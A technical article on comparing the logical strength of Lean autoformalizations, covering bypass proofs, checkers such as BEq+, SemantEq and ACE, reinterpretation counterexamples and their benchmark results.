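The hardest checks are those in which the proof must construct something before it can use the antecedent or reach the goal. BEq's model failed at one such check even though the object was simple. To get from "f(x) = f(y) for all x and y" to "there is a c such that f is always c", the proof has to supply a value for c, such as f(0).

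E and A from the pool need a cleverer construction. E covers only closed intervals, so it seems to have no bearing on an arbitrary compact set K. But suppose K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K. Choose an interval [a, b] that contains K, and define a new function g on it:

g(x) = e^f(x) if x is in K, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

The function g may jump at the edge of K, but only downward as x leaves K, because e^f(x) is positive. So g is upper semicontinuous, and by E it attains a maximum on [a, b]. This maximum is positive, so it occurs at a point of K. Since the exponential function is increasing, f attains its maximum on K at the same point. E therefore implies A, although the direction rule couldn't determine whether it does.

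The fixed cascades wouldn't produce g, even with a longer time limit. Li and colleagues gave their own fixed search about nine times as much computing time and gained at most three pairs, because many of the pairs it missed needed a step it couldn't take, such as building a new object. A language model might propose g, and Lean could then check the rest of the argument.

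## Reject proofs that do not use their assumption

Lean would also accept a much shorter proof that E implies A. Mathlib already contains the extreme value theorem, so a prover can ignore E and cite the library. The same shortcut works with C as the antecedent:

```lean
theorem A_from_C (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
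  obtain ⟨x, hx, hmax⟩ := compact.exists_isMaxOn nonempty cont
  exact ⟨x, hx, isMaxOn_iff.mp hmax⟩
```

The file assumes C above this theorem, but the proof never mentions C. The `obtain` line takes the maximum from Mathlib's theorem, and the last line restates it in A's wording. This is a bypass proof, meaning that it validly proves an implication by proving the goal without using the antecedent. Counting it as evidence would rank C at least as strong as the extreme value theorem, even though a proof of C needs no analysis.

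### Why unrestricted implication leaves two classes

Unrestricted implication allows any proof the library allows, including bypass proofs. If T is a theorem, every statement S implies it, because a proof of T also proves that S implies T. If Lean can refute S, S implies every T, because anything follows from a contradiction. The only remaining case is a true S and a false T, where the implication fails, assuming Lean's logic is consistent.

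A statement is decided if there is a Lean proof of it or of its negation. Decided statements with the same truth value imply each other, and every false one implies every true one. Unrestricted implication therefore sorts the decided candidates in any pool into at most two classes, with the false statements ranked as stronger than the true ones.

In the running pool, B is false and the other four are theorems, so B is alone at the top and A, C, D and E form a single class below it. The order no longer separates the extreme value theorem from its trivialized and vacuous versions, C and D. It shows only that B is false, and refuting B directly with the empty set takes less work.

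### Why stronger provers make it worse

*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* gives the extreme example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A Lean proof that 1 + 1 = 2 implies Fermat's Last Theorem amounts to a proof of the theorem itself, so for years nobody could write one. Anthropic's model Claude has now formalized the proof of the theorem in Lean, which took eleven days and six billion output tokens according to *AIProver*. With that proof in the library, the implication can be proved in one line, although neither statement has changed.

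A weak prover hides the collapse because it can't find bypass proofs of difficult theorems. *Structure-Aware Equivalence* ran BEq+ on 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs labeled "inequivalent". BEq+ accepted 2 of them with its own tactics, 4 with help from the proof-search program Aesop, and 16 with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. Better proof search made the test less accurate on these pairs, though it still accepted under 1% of them.

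Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024, when they varied the tactics that BEq's model could use. BEq accepted no inequivalent pairs with the usual eleven tactics, but up to three of the 130 when they allowed every tactic. Restricting the prover therefore helps somewhat, but only because it makes the prover worse at proving theorems.

### Open conjectures

A bypass proof of an implication proves the goal without using the antecedent, so finding one would settle the goal. Deriving a contradiction from the antecedent would refute it. So while the antecedent and the goal are both open conjectures, any known proof of the implication must use the antecedent.

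Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, implies the weak Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. This follows because subtracting 3 from the odd number leaves an even number above 2. While both conjectures were open, this argument showed how they compared in strength. Harald Helfgott proved the weak conjecture in 2013, so every statement now implies it, and the fact that Goldbach's conjecture does is no longer informative, though the subtraction argument is as informative as before.

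A pool of candidates for an open conjecture is only partly protected from proofs that do not use their assumption. A candidate weak enough to prove in Lean joins the true class, and one strong enough to refute in Lean joins the false class. The order is meaningful only among the candidates that stay open, and only until someone settles the conjecture.

### The older answer from logic

Logicians already had a way to compare theorems that are all true. In reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman founded in the 1970s, they choose a base theory too weak to prove the theorems and ask which ones imply which others over that base. Because the base theory can't prove the conclusion of such an implication by itself, any proof of the implication has to use the assumption.

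The usual base is RCA₀. Roughly speaking, it guarantees that a set of natural numbers exists only if a computer program can decide which numbers belong to it. RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, but it doesn't prove the extreme value theorem for the interval from 0 to 1. Over RCA₀, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, implies the extreme value theorem, but the converse fails. The three theorems are therefore at different levels over RCA₀, even though unrestricted implication in Lean puts them in one class. C would be at the lowest level.

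This method is a problem for translations because it also separates different wordings of one claim. Mathematicians treat "compact" and "closed and bounded" as two descriptions of the same subsets of the real line. But proving that every cover of the interval from 0 to 1 by open intervals has a finite subcover, which is the usual sense of "compact", takes exactly as much strength over RCA₀ as proving the extreme value theorem. A base theory that can't prove the extreme value theorem therefore can't prove that the two wordings are equivalent. Lean also has no setting that replaces its logic with RCA₀, so the remedies for Lean keep the full library and restrict the proof instead.

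### Look for the antecedent's name

The simplest remedy is to require the proof to mention the antecedent. BEq does this, and so does Poiroux and colleagues' narrower check, BEqL. They restricted its library search because otherwise it could treat any two true theorems as equivalent. This rule catches the proof of A from C above, but adding one line gets around it:

```lean
  have unused := C K f compact nonempty cont
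```

The proof now applies C and never uses the result. Language models write proofs like this without being asked to deceive anyone. Li and colleagues give an example about the center of a group, the set of elements that commute with every other element. The reference states that the center of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centers, and the candidate states that the two are equal as sets. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the candidate from the reference in two lines. The first unpacks the reference and stores the result under a name that never appears again, and the second cites a library theorem that is exactly the goal.

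BEq+ checks for the antecedent's name only in its first library search. Its other strategies insert the name themselves, which doesn't guarantee that Lean uses the antecedent. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the antecedent concludes that two sets are disjoint, and the goal is to show that two disjoint closed sets have disjoint open neighborhoods. BEq+ tries to derive disjointness from the antecedent, but Lean takes it from the goal's own hypotheses instead. A library theorem then completes the proof, so the antecedent's name appears in the script but not in the proof term.

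The opposite direction of the same pair shows that the antecedent can appear in the proof term even when the proof doesn't need it. The goal is to show that the sets are disjoint, and the antecedent is the theorem about neighborhoods. To apply that theorem, the proof must first show that the sets are disjoint, which is already the goal. It then obtains the neighborhoods and uses them to deduce again that the sets are disjoint.

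### Discard statements that are provable alone

*AIProver* instead checks whether automation can prove either statement alone before accepting a match. If so, it counts both directions as failed. Its example is the theorem that n + 0 = n for every n, with 3 + 0 = 3 as the candidate. Each implies the other only because both can be proved on their own. The rule does not apply when `exact?` has closed both directions using the other statement.

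This rule may suit *AIProver*, which scores translations of research mathematics that automated provers seldom prove outright, but it rejects too much in a pool of translations of a textbook theorem. C and D have very short proofs, and A follows from one library theorem. If the prover can find these proofs, the rule rejects the genuine proofs that B implies A, that A implies C and that A implies D. If the prover can also prove E, the rule rejects every implication in the pool.

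Stronger provers therefore harm *AIProver*'s rule too, because they make it reject more pairs, whereas they make unrestricted implication accept more. Under either rule, the verdict on two fixed statements can change when Mathlib gains a theorem.

### SemantEq's four permitted steps

Li and colleagues decide in advance which changes to a statement are acceptable, before any prover runs. In SemantEq, a statement S derives a statement T if a chain of permitted steps leads from S to T. There are four kinds of step:

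| Step | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | replacing a part with a logically equivalent part built from the same basic formulas | changing "compact and nonempty" to "nonempty and compact" |
| Bridge rewriting | replacing one side of a library equation or "if and only if" with the other side | changing "compact" to "closed and bounded" |
| Change of variables | adding an unused variable in front, or replacing a "for all" variable with a particular term | replacing f with −g |
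| Structural weakening | dropping half of an "and", adding an alternative with "or", replacing a named example with "there exists", adding a hypothesis, or removing one that the others imply by logic alone | adding "K is empty" to A, which gives D |

A basic formula is an equation or a predicate applied to objects, such as "x is in K". Every basic formula in a rearranged part must affect that part's truth value, so a rearrangement can't add a clause that has no effect, such as "or 0 = 1 and 0 ≠ 1". A bridge is any library theorem whose conclusion is an equation or an "if and only if", except pure laws of logic.

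Each step preserves implication, so if S derives T, the library is enough to prove that S implies T. Li and colleagues call two statements SemantEq when each derives the other, but a strength order needs derivation in only one direction. Derivation is reflexive, and it is transitive because joining two chains makes another chain.

The conclusion of A is that some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. In the pool, A can be derived from B in one step by adding the hypothesis that K is nonempty. Deriving D from A also takes one step, and deriving C from A takes four.

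1. Repeat "x is in K" next to the inequality. This is a rearrangement, since the formula was there already.
2. Replace that inner x with "there exists an x′". The conclusion is now that some x is in K, and for every y in K there is an x′ in K with f(y) ≤ f(x′).
3. Separate the two halves, which no longer share a variable.
4. Drop the half that says some x is in K. What remains is C's conclusion.

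No chain without bridges leads from C back to A. Li and colleagues prove that if S derives T without bridges, then S implies T under every interpretation of the mathematical symbols. This logic-only implication needs no library theorem. C does not imply A in this sense. If "compact" is interpreted as true of every set, C still holds, because x = y still works. But A becomes false, because it would imply that f(x) = x has a maximum on the whole real line.

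SemantEq needs bridges to replace "compact" with "closed and bounded", but they weaken the guarantee. A bridge may have hypotheses, and the definition allows any library theorem, however deep, to be used to prove them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a bridge used in this way can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. The definition alone therefore doesn't prevent the collapse, and the result also depends heavily on the programs that apply it.

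### How SemantEq audits a proof

SemantEq-Eval is a search program that uses no language model. It applies four audits in each direction:

- **Relevance** runs before the search. It splits the goal into parts and tries to prove each part without the antecedent, skipping any part that the antecedent itself asserts. If it succeeds, it refuses the direction. An example is a goal that adds "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the claim that √2 is irrational.
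- **Proof-term grading** checks every theorem in the finished proof term. It allows the antecedent, logical rules, bridges and a few other kinds of fact, including 16 basic ones about numbers.
- **The explosion check** refuses a proof that derives a contradiction and concludes the goal from it. It blocks the proof that "some number is both even and not even" implies "some real number both is and isn't zero".
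- **Antecedent-free replay** repeats the successful steps without the antecedent and refuses the proof if they still reach the goal.

To test these audits, Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs. They took 50 from ProofNetVerif and constructed the other 50 so that a simple library proof would make each pair look equivalent.

| Type of pair | Pairs | BEq+ accepts | SemantEq-Eval accepts | SemantEq-Eval without audits accepts |
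|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ProofNetVerif | 50 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Real statement with an added claim | 18 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| Neighboring theorem | 14 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated true fact | 14 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 0 | 35 |

Removing only the relevance audit lets in 19 pairs, 15 of which have an added claim. Removing only grading lets in 8 pairs, removing only the explosion check lets in 3, and removing only the replay lets in 2. Without any audits, the search still rejects 65 pairs, so limiting the steps it can take also helps.

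BEq+ accepted 54 of the 100 pairs, but that isn't its error rate, because the set deliberately includes all ten pairs it wrongly accepted in the ProofNetVerif test. That test had 934 non-equivalent pairs, so its error rate there was about 1%. The constructed pairs target a known weakness, and the team that chose them also designed the audits. Li and colleagues also report one false acceptance by SemantEq-Eval outside these tests. The candidate assumed an ordering on a space but never used it, and the search supplied an ordering that the reference doesn't contain.

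The relevance audit is a poor fit for a strength order. If C is provable without A, then A still derives C by the definition, but the audit rejects that direction if the search's own procedures find the proof that doesn't use A. The audit would then fail to place a trivialized candidate below the faithful one, which is one of the most useful things an order can do. Li and colleagues' other program doesn't have this problem.

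### Auditing proofs by a language model

SemantEq-ProofAudit examines a finished proof from any prover. It follows the argument from the antecedent to the goal and allows only the antecedent, logical rules and bridges on that path. Other library facts may justify a rewrite or satisfy a hypothesis of the antecedent. If the proof splits into cases or proves two halves of an "and", each part must use the antecedent. It has no relevance audit, so the proof of C from A in the previous section should pass even though C has an easier proof.

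The program also checks the proofs of lemmas. A prover could state "S if and only if T" as a lemma, prove S and T separately from the library, and use the lemma to derive T from S. The final proof uses its antecedent, but the lemma's proof is a bypass proof. SemantEq-ProofAudit therefore checks each direction of the lemma as if it were an implication between candidates.

One rejected proof involves a theorem from a textbook by Walter Rudin, that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most any upper bound. The candidate states it for linear orders, where any two elements are comparable, and the reference states it for partial orders, where they need not be. The reference is more general, but GPT-5.6 Sol derived it from the candidate by applying the candidate to the two truth values, which Lean orders by implication. Let x be the lower bound in the reference, y the upper bound and a an element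 of the set. The proof applies the candidate to a new set containing only the proposition "x ≤ a", with "true" as its lower bound and "x ≤ y" as its upper bound. The candidate then shows that "true" implies x ≤ y.

Applying the candidate this way requires proving that x ≤ a and that x ≤ a implies x ≤ y, which together already give the goal. The proof as written needs the candidate, but the candidate contributes nothing mathematical. SemantEq-ProofAudit rejects the proof because the goal does not involve truth values.

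Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions of 511 pairs, 104 of which they judged non-equivalent. The model proved both directions for 43 of the 104 when the prompt encouraged shortcuts, and for 45 when the prompt set no restrictions. SemantEq-ProofAudit accepted none of the 104 in both directions, though it often certified one direction.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. All 511 pairs were originally labeled "equivalent" or came from a small collection believed to be equivalent. For 88 of the 104, the review that changed the labels began because neither program had certified both directions. People made the final decisions, but the audit helped choose the pairs it was tested on. A better test would use the 832 ProofNetVerif pairs labeled non-equivalent from the start, but Li and colleagues didn't run the model on those.

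One of the changed labels is also debatable. The reference for a 1983 olympiad problem uses functions whose values are positive by definition, while the candidate uses ordinary real functions and lists positivity as a condition. A hand-written Lean proof shows that the two are equivalent. Four rounds of revised proofs failed the audit, and Li and colleagues then decided that the candidate contains an extra claim. Many mathematicians would probably accept both versions as translations of the problem.

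The audit can also be too strict for ordering a pool, so a strength order based on it will miss some implications that depend on real mathematics. In another proof it rejects, the antecedent is that an open map sends any given open set to an open set, and the goal is that restricting the map to an open subset gives another open map. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof applies the antecedent to a smaller open set, which is an ordinary way to use a general statement. SemantEq-ProofAudit rejects the proof because the smaller set isn't among the objects that the goal starts with. The proof of A from E would probably fail too, since it needs facts such as e^x > 0 that are neither equations nor "if and only if" statements.

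### Compare hypotheses and conclusions separately

*Structure-Aware Equivalence* avoids whole-statement implications. Its relation, also called Structure-Aware Equivalence (SAE), matches the variables of the two statements and then compares their parts. Suppose that one says "if H, then P" and the other "if H′, then P′". They are equivalent when the library proves both

H ↔ H′ and P ↔ P′,

in each case without assuming H or H′. If neither statement has hypotheses, SAE compares the two sides of each equation or inequality instead. A statement with hypotheses is never equivalent to one without. That rules out Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2, since the former has the hypothesis that n is greater than 2.

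A program called ACE tries to prove or refute these comparisons, and reports "inconclusive" if it can do neither. *Structure-Aware Equivalence* tested ACE and BEq+ on 50 pairs of unrelated true statements, such as n · 1 = n for numbers and s = s for strings of text. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs, depending on its prover, and ACE accepted none. The pairs were chosen to expose this fault, so the results don't measure how often BEq+ would make the mistake in real translations.

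ACE also rejects many correct rewordings. Of 787 ProofNetVerif pairs that a second review confirmed as equivalent, ACE accepted 57% to 59% and classified about 32% as inequivalent. BEq+ accepted 59% to 69%. In one pair, the reference assumes that x is nilpotent, and the candidate writes out the definition, which is that some power of x is zero. ACE rejects this pair because the written-out definition adds a variable for the exponent.

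The collapse can also occur on a smaller scale within SAE. The statements "if n > 0, then n + 0 = n" and "if n > 0, then n · 1 = n" have identical hypotheses, and both conclusions hold for every n. The library therefore proves that the conclusions are equivalent, so SAE counts the two statements as the same. Candidate C's conclusion is also true without its hypotheses, so SAE can't distinguish C from a statement with the same hypotheses and the conclusion that f(y) = f(y) for every y in K.

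SAE does distinguish A from B, C and D, but it doesn't order them by strength. A one-way version would be easy to define. S would be at least as strong as T if T's hypotheses implied S's hypotheses and S's conclusion implied T's conclusion. But both comparisons would again be implications, and a conclusion that is always true would follow from any other conclusion by a bypass proof.

### The maximum and the minimum

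Restricting the steps also doesn't guarantee that statements which derive each other mean the same thing. For example, a sixth version of the extreme value theorem could keep A's hypotheses but conclude that f attains its minimum. A model could produce this version from A by swapping the two sides of the inequality. Li and colleagues don't discuss this pair, so I check it here using their definition.

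Start from A, which holds for every K and every f.

1. Add an unused function g in front of the statement, and replace f with −g. Both are changes of variables. The result says that if K is compact and nonempty and −g is continuous on K, then −g attains its maximum on K.
2. Replace "−g is continuous on K" with "g is continuous on K". This requires a bridge.
3. Replace −g(y) ≤ −g(x) with g(x) ≤ g(y), which requires another bridge.

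The result is the minimum theorem, apart from the name of the function and the order of the variables. The same steps lead back from the minimum theorem to A, so the two are SemantEq.

The argument depends on Mathlib having both bridges. The one for inequalities is a standard "if and only if" lemma. The one for continuity follows from a general Mathlib theorem that composing a function with a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) doesn't change whether the function is continuous on a set. This theorem applies because negation is a homeomorphism of the real line. It would not be enough to have a theorem that −g is continuous whenever g is, because bridges have to work in both directions.

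A Lean proof of one direction is short:

```lean
theorem Min_from_A (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f x ≤ f y := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx, hmax⟩ := A K (-f) compact nonempty cont.neg
  exact ⟨x, hx, fun y hy => neg_le_neg_iff.mp (hmax y hy)⟩
```

SemantEq-Eval's search would probably miss this proof because it can't construct −f. SemantEq-ProofAudit should accept the proof under its published rules, because −f comes from the goal's f, the continuity of −f comes from a hypothesis of the goal, and the last line uses a bridge.

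SAE rejects the pair because it allows variables to be renamed but not replaced with other terms. It must therefore compare the two conclusions for the same f, without assuming that K is compact. The conclusions aren't equivalent, because on the interval (0, 1] the function f(x) = x attains its maximum but not its minimum.

SAE gives the better answer here for judging a translation, because a person who asked for the maximum theorem and received the minimum theorem would call that a mistake. SemantEq is right for comparing strength, since each theorem follows easily from the other. If a pool contains both, they belong in the same class, and choosing between them requires the English sentence.

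## Handle implications that cannot be proved

An implication is unresolved when a check neither proves nor refutes it. BEq and BEq+ report this as "not equivalent". *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026), which uses BEq+ to compare translations of reworded problems, warns that this verdict isn't definitive evidence of a difference in meaning. In a strength order, a program that counts every unproved implication as false will treat two equivalent candidates as incomparable whenever its prover fails in both directions.

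### Five causes of failure

The implication may simply not hold. A does not imply B, because A is a theorem and B is false.

An implication may hold even if the prover finds no proof. The fixed cascades fail to find the proof of A from E, which needs a new function, but they also fail on much easier pairs. In one *ITPEval* problem, the reference lists two hypotheses separately and the translation joins them into one. The two statements are equivalent, but the script hit Lean's recursion limit.

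Lean's axioms may neither prove nor refute the implication. Suppose the claim is that there are as many integers as natural numbers. One candidate is that a one-to-one correspondence exists, which is easy to prove. Another is `ℕ = ℤ`, meaning that the two types are the same, which Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute. Since the first candidate is a theorem, the axioms also can't settle whether it implies the second. This is probably rare outside set theory, but a candidate that equates two types is a warning sign.

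A prover may also find a valid proof that the audit rejects. SemantEq-ProofAudit would probably reject the proof of A from E, although the proof makes real use of E.

Finally, the check may never have run properly, and a failure of this kind is not evidence about logical strength. Two candidates can each compile alone but clash in one file, or a script may fail to find the theorem in a model's output. *ITPEval* counts 26 such extraction errors among its 148 failures. Li and colleagues left out 149 of the 1,452 test pairs in ProofNetVerif because those pairs didn't compile with their version of Lean and Mathlib. They also lost 62 of 4,088 attempted proofs when they moved the proofs to a newer Lean release.

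### Why refutation seldom helps

To refute "S implies T", Lean must prove S and refute T, since an implication fails only when S is true and T is false. If both are true theorems, T can't be refuted, so Lean can't certify in this way that T is strictly weaker than S. Lean also can't refute "C implies A", because that implication has a bypass proof. Refuting an implication between two open conjectures is no easier, since it would settle both.

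Lean can refute four of the 20 possible implications between candidates in the running pool, those from A, C, D and E to B. All four refutations use the fact that B fails for the empty set. Trying to refute each candidate alone is therefore more efficient than trying to refute each implication.

*FaithformBench* (2026) gives a prover each statement and its negation, with two attempts, and records the statement as proved, refuted or inconclusive. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to prove the negation when several agents report that a statement is false. If the pipeline finds a counterexample, it stops trying to prove the statement and checks the translation against the textbook.

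A prover must not conclude that a statement is false because a proof looks hard. *h1* (2026) calls that inference a fallacy in its prover instructions and requires either a counterexample that Lean can check or a proof of the negation. It also requires the model to negate the entire theorem, with every hypothesis inside the negation. The negation of B is "it is not the case that every continuous function on every compact set attains its maximum", not "no continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which is false.

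*Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses two models to find counterexamples. One proposes a concrete example, and the other proves in Lean that it works. Training the second model helped more than training the first, which suggests that proving an example works was harder than proposing one.

If a theorem becomes false without one of its hypotheses, every counterexample must violate that hypothesis, which narrows the search for one. B drops the hypothesis that K is nonempty, so any counterexample to B must have an empty K. In an example from *Learning to Disprove*, the dropped hypothesis is x₁₃ ≠ 420, and the counterexample has x₁₃ = 420.

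### Change what the symbols mean

C and A are both true of the real numbers, but they need not both be true of something else. One way to separate them is to keep their logical form and reinterpret their mathematical symbols:

- The only "numbers" are 0 and 1.
- "At most" means "equal to".
- Every set counts as compact, and every function counts as continuous.

C is still true, because x can be y itself. A is now false, because when K contains both numbers and f leaves each unchanged, A requires a single x that equals both 0 and 1.

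C therefore doesn't imply A by logic alone. Lean can check this argument if variables replace the symbols:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FormA (X : Type) (le : X → X → Prop)
    (Comp : Set X → Prop) (Cont : (X → X) → Set X → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ (K : Set X) (f : X → X), Comp K → K.Nonempty → Cont f K →
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, le (f y) (f x)

def FormC (X : Type) (le : X → X → Prop)
    (Comp : Set X → Prop) (Cont : (X → X) → Set X → Prop) : Prop :=
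  ∀ (K : Set X) (f : X → X), Comp K → K.Nonempty → Cont f K →
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, le (f y) (f x)

theorem C_without_A :
    ∃ X le Comp Cont, FormC X le Comp Cont ∧ ¬ FormA X le Comp Cont := by
  refine ⟨Bool, (· = ·), fun _ => True, fun _ _ => True, ?_, ?_⟩
  · intro K f _ _ _ y hy
    exact ⟨y, hy, rfl⟩
  · intro h
    obtain ⟨x, _, hx⟩ := h Set.univ id trivial ⟨true, trivial⟩ trivial
    have h1 : true = x := hx true trivial
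    have h2 : false = x := hx false trivial
    exact absurd (h1.trans h2.symm) (by decide)
```

The `refine` line supplies the interpretation, which uses Lean's two-element type `Bool` for the numbers. The first bullet proves C's form and the second refutes A's.

The largest test of this method is *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), which compared 4,694 algebraic equations about a single operation, such as the commutative law x·y = y·x. Whether such an equation is true depends on the set and operation chosen, so one example where the first law holds and the second fails shows that the first doesn't imply the second. For instance, the operation on the numbers 0 and 1 that gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise, is commutative but not associative, because (0·0)·1 = 0 and 0·(0·1) = 1.

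The project settled all 22,028,942 implications between different laws and checked the results in Lean. Nearly 63% of the implications were false. Small multiplication tables refuted many of them, but perhaps two dozen needed delicate constructions, and the hardest took months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. No general algorithm can decide all such implications, even though the laws are far simpler than most theorems. Whether one particular law implies another on finite sets was still unresolved in December 2025, although Bolan and colleagues had shown that the implication fails on infinite sets.

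Separating C from A also requires an infinite set if any two numbers must be comparable under "at most". The two-element interpretation reads "at most" as equality, which is reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive but doesn't make different numbers comparable. If comparability is also required, A holds on every finite set, because a finite list of comparable values has a largest one. The earlier interpretation, which keeps the real numbers and calls every set compact, meets this requirement and still separates C from A.

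Reinterpretation can separate too much. For example, it can separate two wordings of one theorem by making "compact" and "closed and bounded" mean different things. Li and colleagues use a more drastic interpretation to prove that "every natural number is at least 0" does not imply, by logic alone, the same statement with "and x = x for every x" added. They interpret equality as a relation that never holds, so the added clause is false.

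The remedy is to fix some facts that every interpretation must respect. If one of these facts is that "compact" means the same as "closed and bounded", then swapping the two terms doesn't change a version's strength, and some interpretation can still make C true and A false. But if the fixed facts include the extreme value theorem itself, no interpretation can do this. Someone has to choose which facts count as mere wording, just as logicians choose a base theory in reverse mathematics.

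### Find an object that separates the parts

Another approach keeps the symbols' usual meanings and compares hypotheses instead of whole theorems. The empty set meets B's hypotheses but not A's. Lean can prove this, and the proof shows which case B adds.

The method also works for two true theorems. The set {0, 1} meets A's condition on K but isn't a closed interval, so E doesn't cover it. The function on [0, 1] that is 1 at 0 and 0 everywhere else meets E's condition but isn't continuous, so A doesn't cover it. Neither theorem's hypotheses therefore include the other's. The theorems are still comparable, because E implies A by the construction of g. A separating object is evidence about what a statement covers, but it may not settle whether one statement implies the other.

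ACE, the program from *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, automates this comparison for both the hypotheses and the conclusions. It returns "inequivalent" only if it can refute every way of matching the variables, or if the statements' structures rule out a match from the start. It spends up to ten minutes on each pair.

A and B fail this comparison because the empty set satisfies the hypotheses of only one of them. A and C have the same hypotheses, but their conclusions differ on the empty set. C's conclusion is true of it because there is no y to check, while A's is false. A and C both exclude the empty set, so this difference lies outside the cases they cover. When two true theorems have the same hypotheses, their conclusions can differ only outside those cases, because both conclusions hold wherever the hypotheses do.

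ACE can therefore certify a difference that few readers would care about. It distinguishes "if P, then Q" from "if P, then P and Q", which always say the same thing. Here are its verdicts, in percent, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the prover:

| Pairs | Equivalent | Inequivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787 that a second review confirmed as equivalent | 58.6 | 31.9 | 9.5 |
| 340 labeled equivalent, but not confirmed by the review | 0.3 | 83.2 | 16.5 |
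| 2,236 labeled inequivalent | 0.2 | 90.2 | 9.7 |
| 50 with a small change of meaning | 0 | 74 | 26 |

A better prover doesn't reduce the share of faithful rewordings that ACE certifies as inequivalent. The share is almost the same with Aesop, a much simpler search program. Most of these verdicts come from ACE's strict rules for matching variables, as with the written-out definition of "nilpotent".

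Across the first three rows, about one in ten of ACE's "inequivalent" verdicts is for a confirmed rewording. The share would be higher in a pool with more equivalent candidates, rising to roughly a quarter if half of all pairs were equivalent. ACE's certificate proves that two statements differ in structure, which helps locate a change but is not enough to put two candidates in different places in a strength order.

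### More search time adds little

Even good tools often miss equivalences. SemantEq-Eval misses about a third of the equivalent pairs in the ProofNetVerif test set (65.6% recall with Li and colleagues' corrected labels).

Giving the search more computing time barely increases the number of equivalent pairs it accepts. On a set of 407 such pairs, the standard search accepted 266 in 3.45 hours. Increasing the time 8.9-fold, to 30.67 hours, added at most three pairs. Two came from doubling the number of library theorems and one from allowing a second rewrite in a row. Eight other settings that needed more computing added none.

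The median time stayed at two seconds while the mean rose from about 30 seconds to 271, so the extra time went to pairs that failed anyway. Besides new objects, some of these pairs may need an equivalence that Mathlib doesn't state and the search can't prove.

Changing the prover helped much more. With the best of four prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote proofs that passed the audit in both directions for 330 of the 407 pairs. That prompt told the model to derive every part of the goal from the antecedent, whereas one that encouraged shortcuts gave 309 pairs. The fixed search accepted 11 pairs that the model missed with the best prompt, so the two methods together covered 341 pairs, or 84%.

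With the best prompt, the model still missed 77 pairs. In 20 of them, at least one direction had no proof that compiled, and in the other 57, the audit rejected a proof that compiled. With a strong prover, then, the audit causes more failures than the proof search does. Some of the rejected proofs could probably be fixed, because the model had only one session per pair and was never shown why a proof was rejected. In a separate test on a variant of the 1983 olympiad problem, one direction passed at once and the other passed after three rounds of revision.

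### What repeated failure suggests

Failure is still evidence, and it prompted the review behind 88 of Li and colleagues' changes from "equivalent" to "non-equivalent".

The results for all 511 pairs in the model test give a rough idea of how strong this evidence is. A failure to prove both directions counts against equivalence to the extent that it happens more often with non-equivalent pairs than with equivalent ones:

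| Method | Equivalent pairs it misses | Non-equivalent pairs it rejects | Odds against equivalence rise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 40% | 98% | 2.5 times |
| SemantEq-Eval | 35% | 100% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the best prompt, audited | 19% | 100% | 5.3 times |

If two candidates have a 50% chance of being equivalent, that chance falls to about 29% when BEq+ fails to prove equivalence, and to about 16% when the audited model fails. A stronger prover's failure is better evidence that the candidates are not equivalent, as long as the audit still rejects bypass proofs.

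These factors are probably too high, because the choice of which labels to review depended partly on the failures. The three methods also tend to fail on the same difficult pairs, so multiplying the factors would exaggerate the evidence.

### The effect on grouping

Missed proofs can split a class of equivalent candidates, which would distort any vote over classes. How often this happens depends on whether the program uses transitivity.

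Take four equivalent candidates, and suppose that the prover confirms each of the six pairs with probability 0.65, independently of the others. If every pair needs its own confirmation, all four stay in one class with probability

0.65⁶ ≈ 0.08.

With transitivity, a chain is enough. If the prover confirms A₁ ↔ A₂, A₂ ↔ A₃ and A₃ ↔ A₄, all four belong together. Three confirmed pairs connect the candidates in 16 of the 20 possible cases, and in the other four they form a triangle that leaves one candidate out. Four or more confirmed pairs always connect them. The probability is therefore

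16(0.65³)(0.35³) + 15(0.65⁴)(0.35²) + 6(0.65⁵)(0.35) + 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.84.

One-way proofs help a little more, because a loop of them also puts candidates in the same class. SemantEq-Eval proved exactly one direction for 14% of the equivalent pairs, and including one-way proofs at that rate raises the probability to about 0.87.

The advantage of transitivity grows with the number of candidates. For ten equivalent candidates, the probability is above 0.99 with transitivity and practically zero without it. Bolan and colleagues used transitivity and a symmetry that reverses the order of multiplication, so they had to prove only 0.13% of their true implications directly.

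Real pools will do worse than 0.84 because failures aren't independent. A candidate with an awkward definition is hard to connect to any of the others, so it is likely to end up alone.

### The price of transitivity

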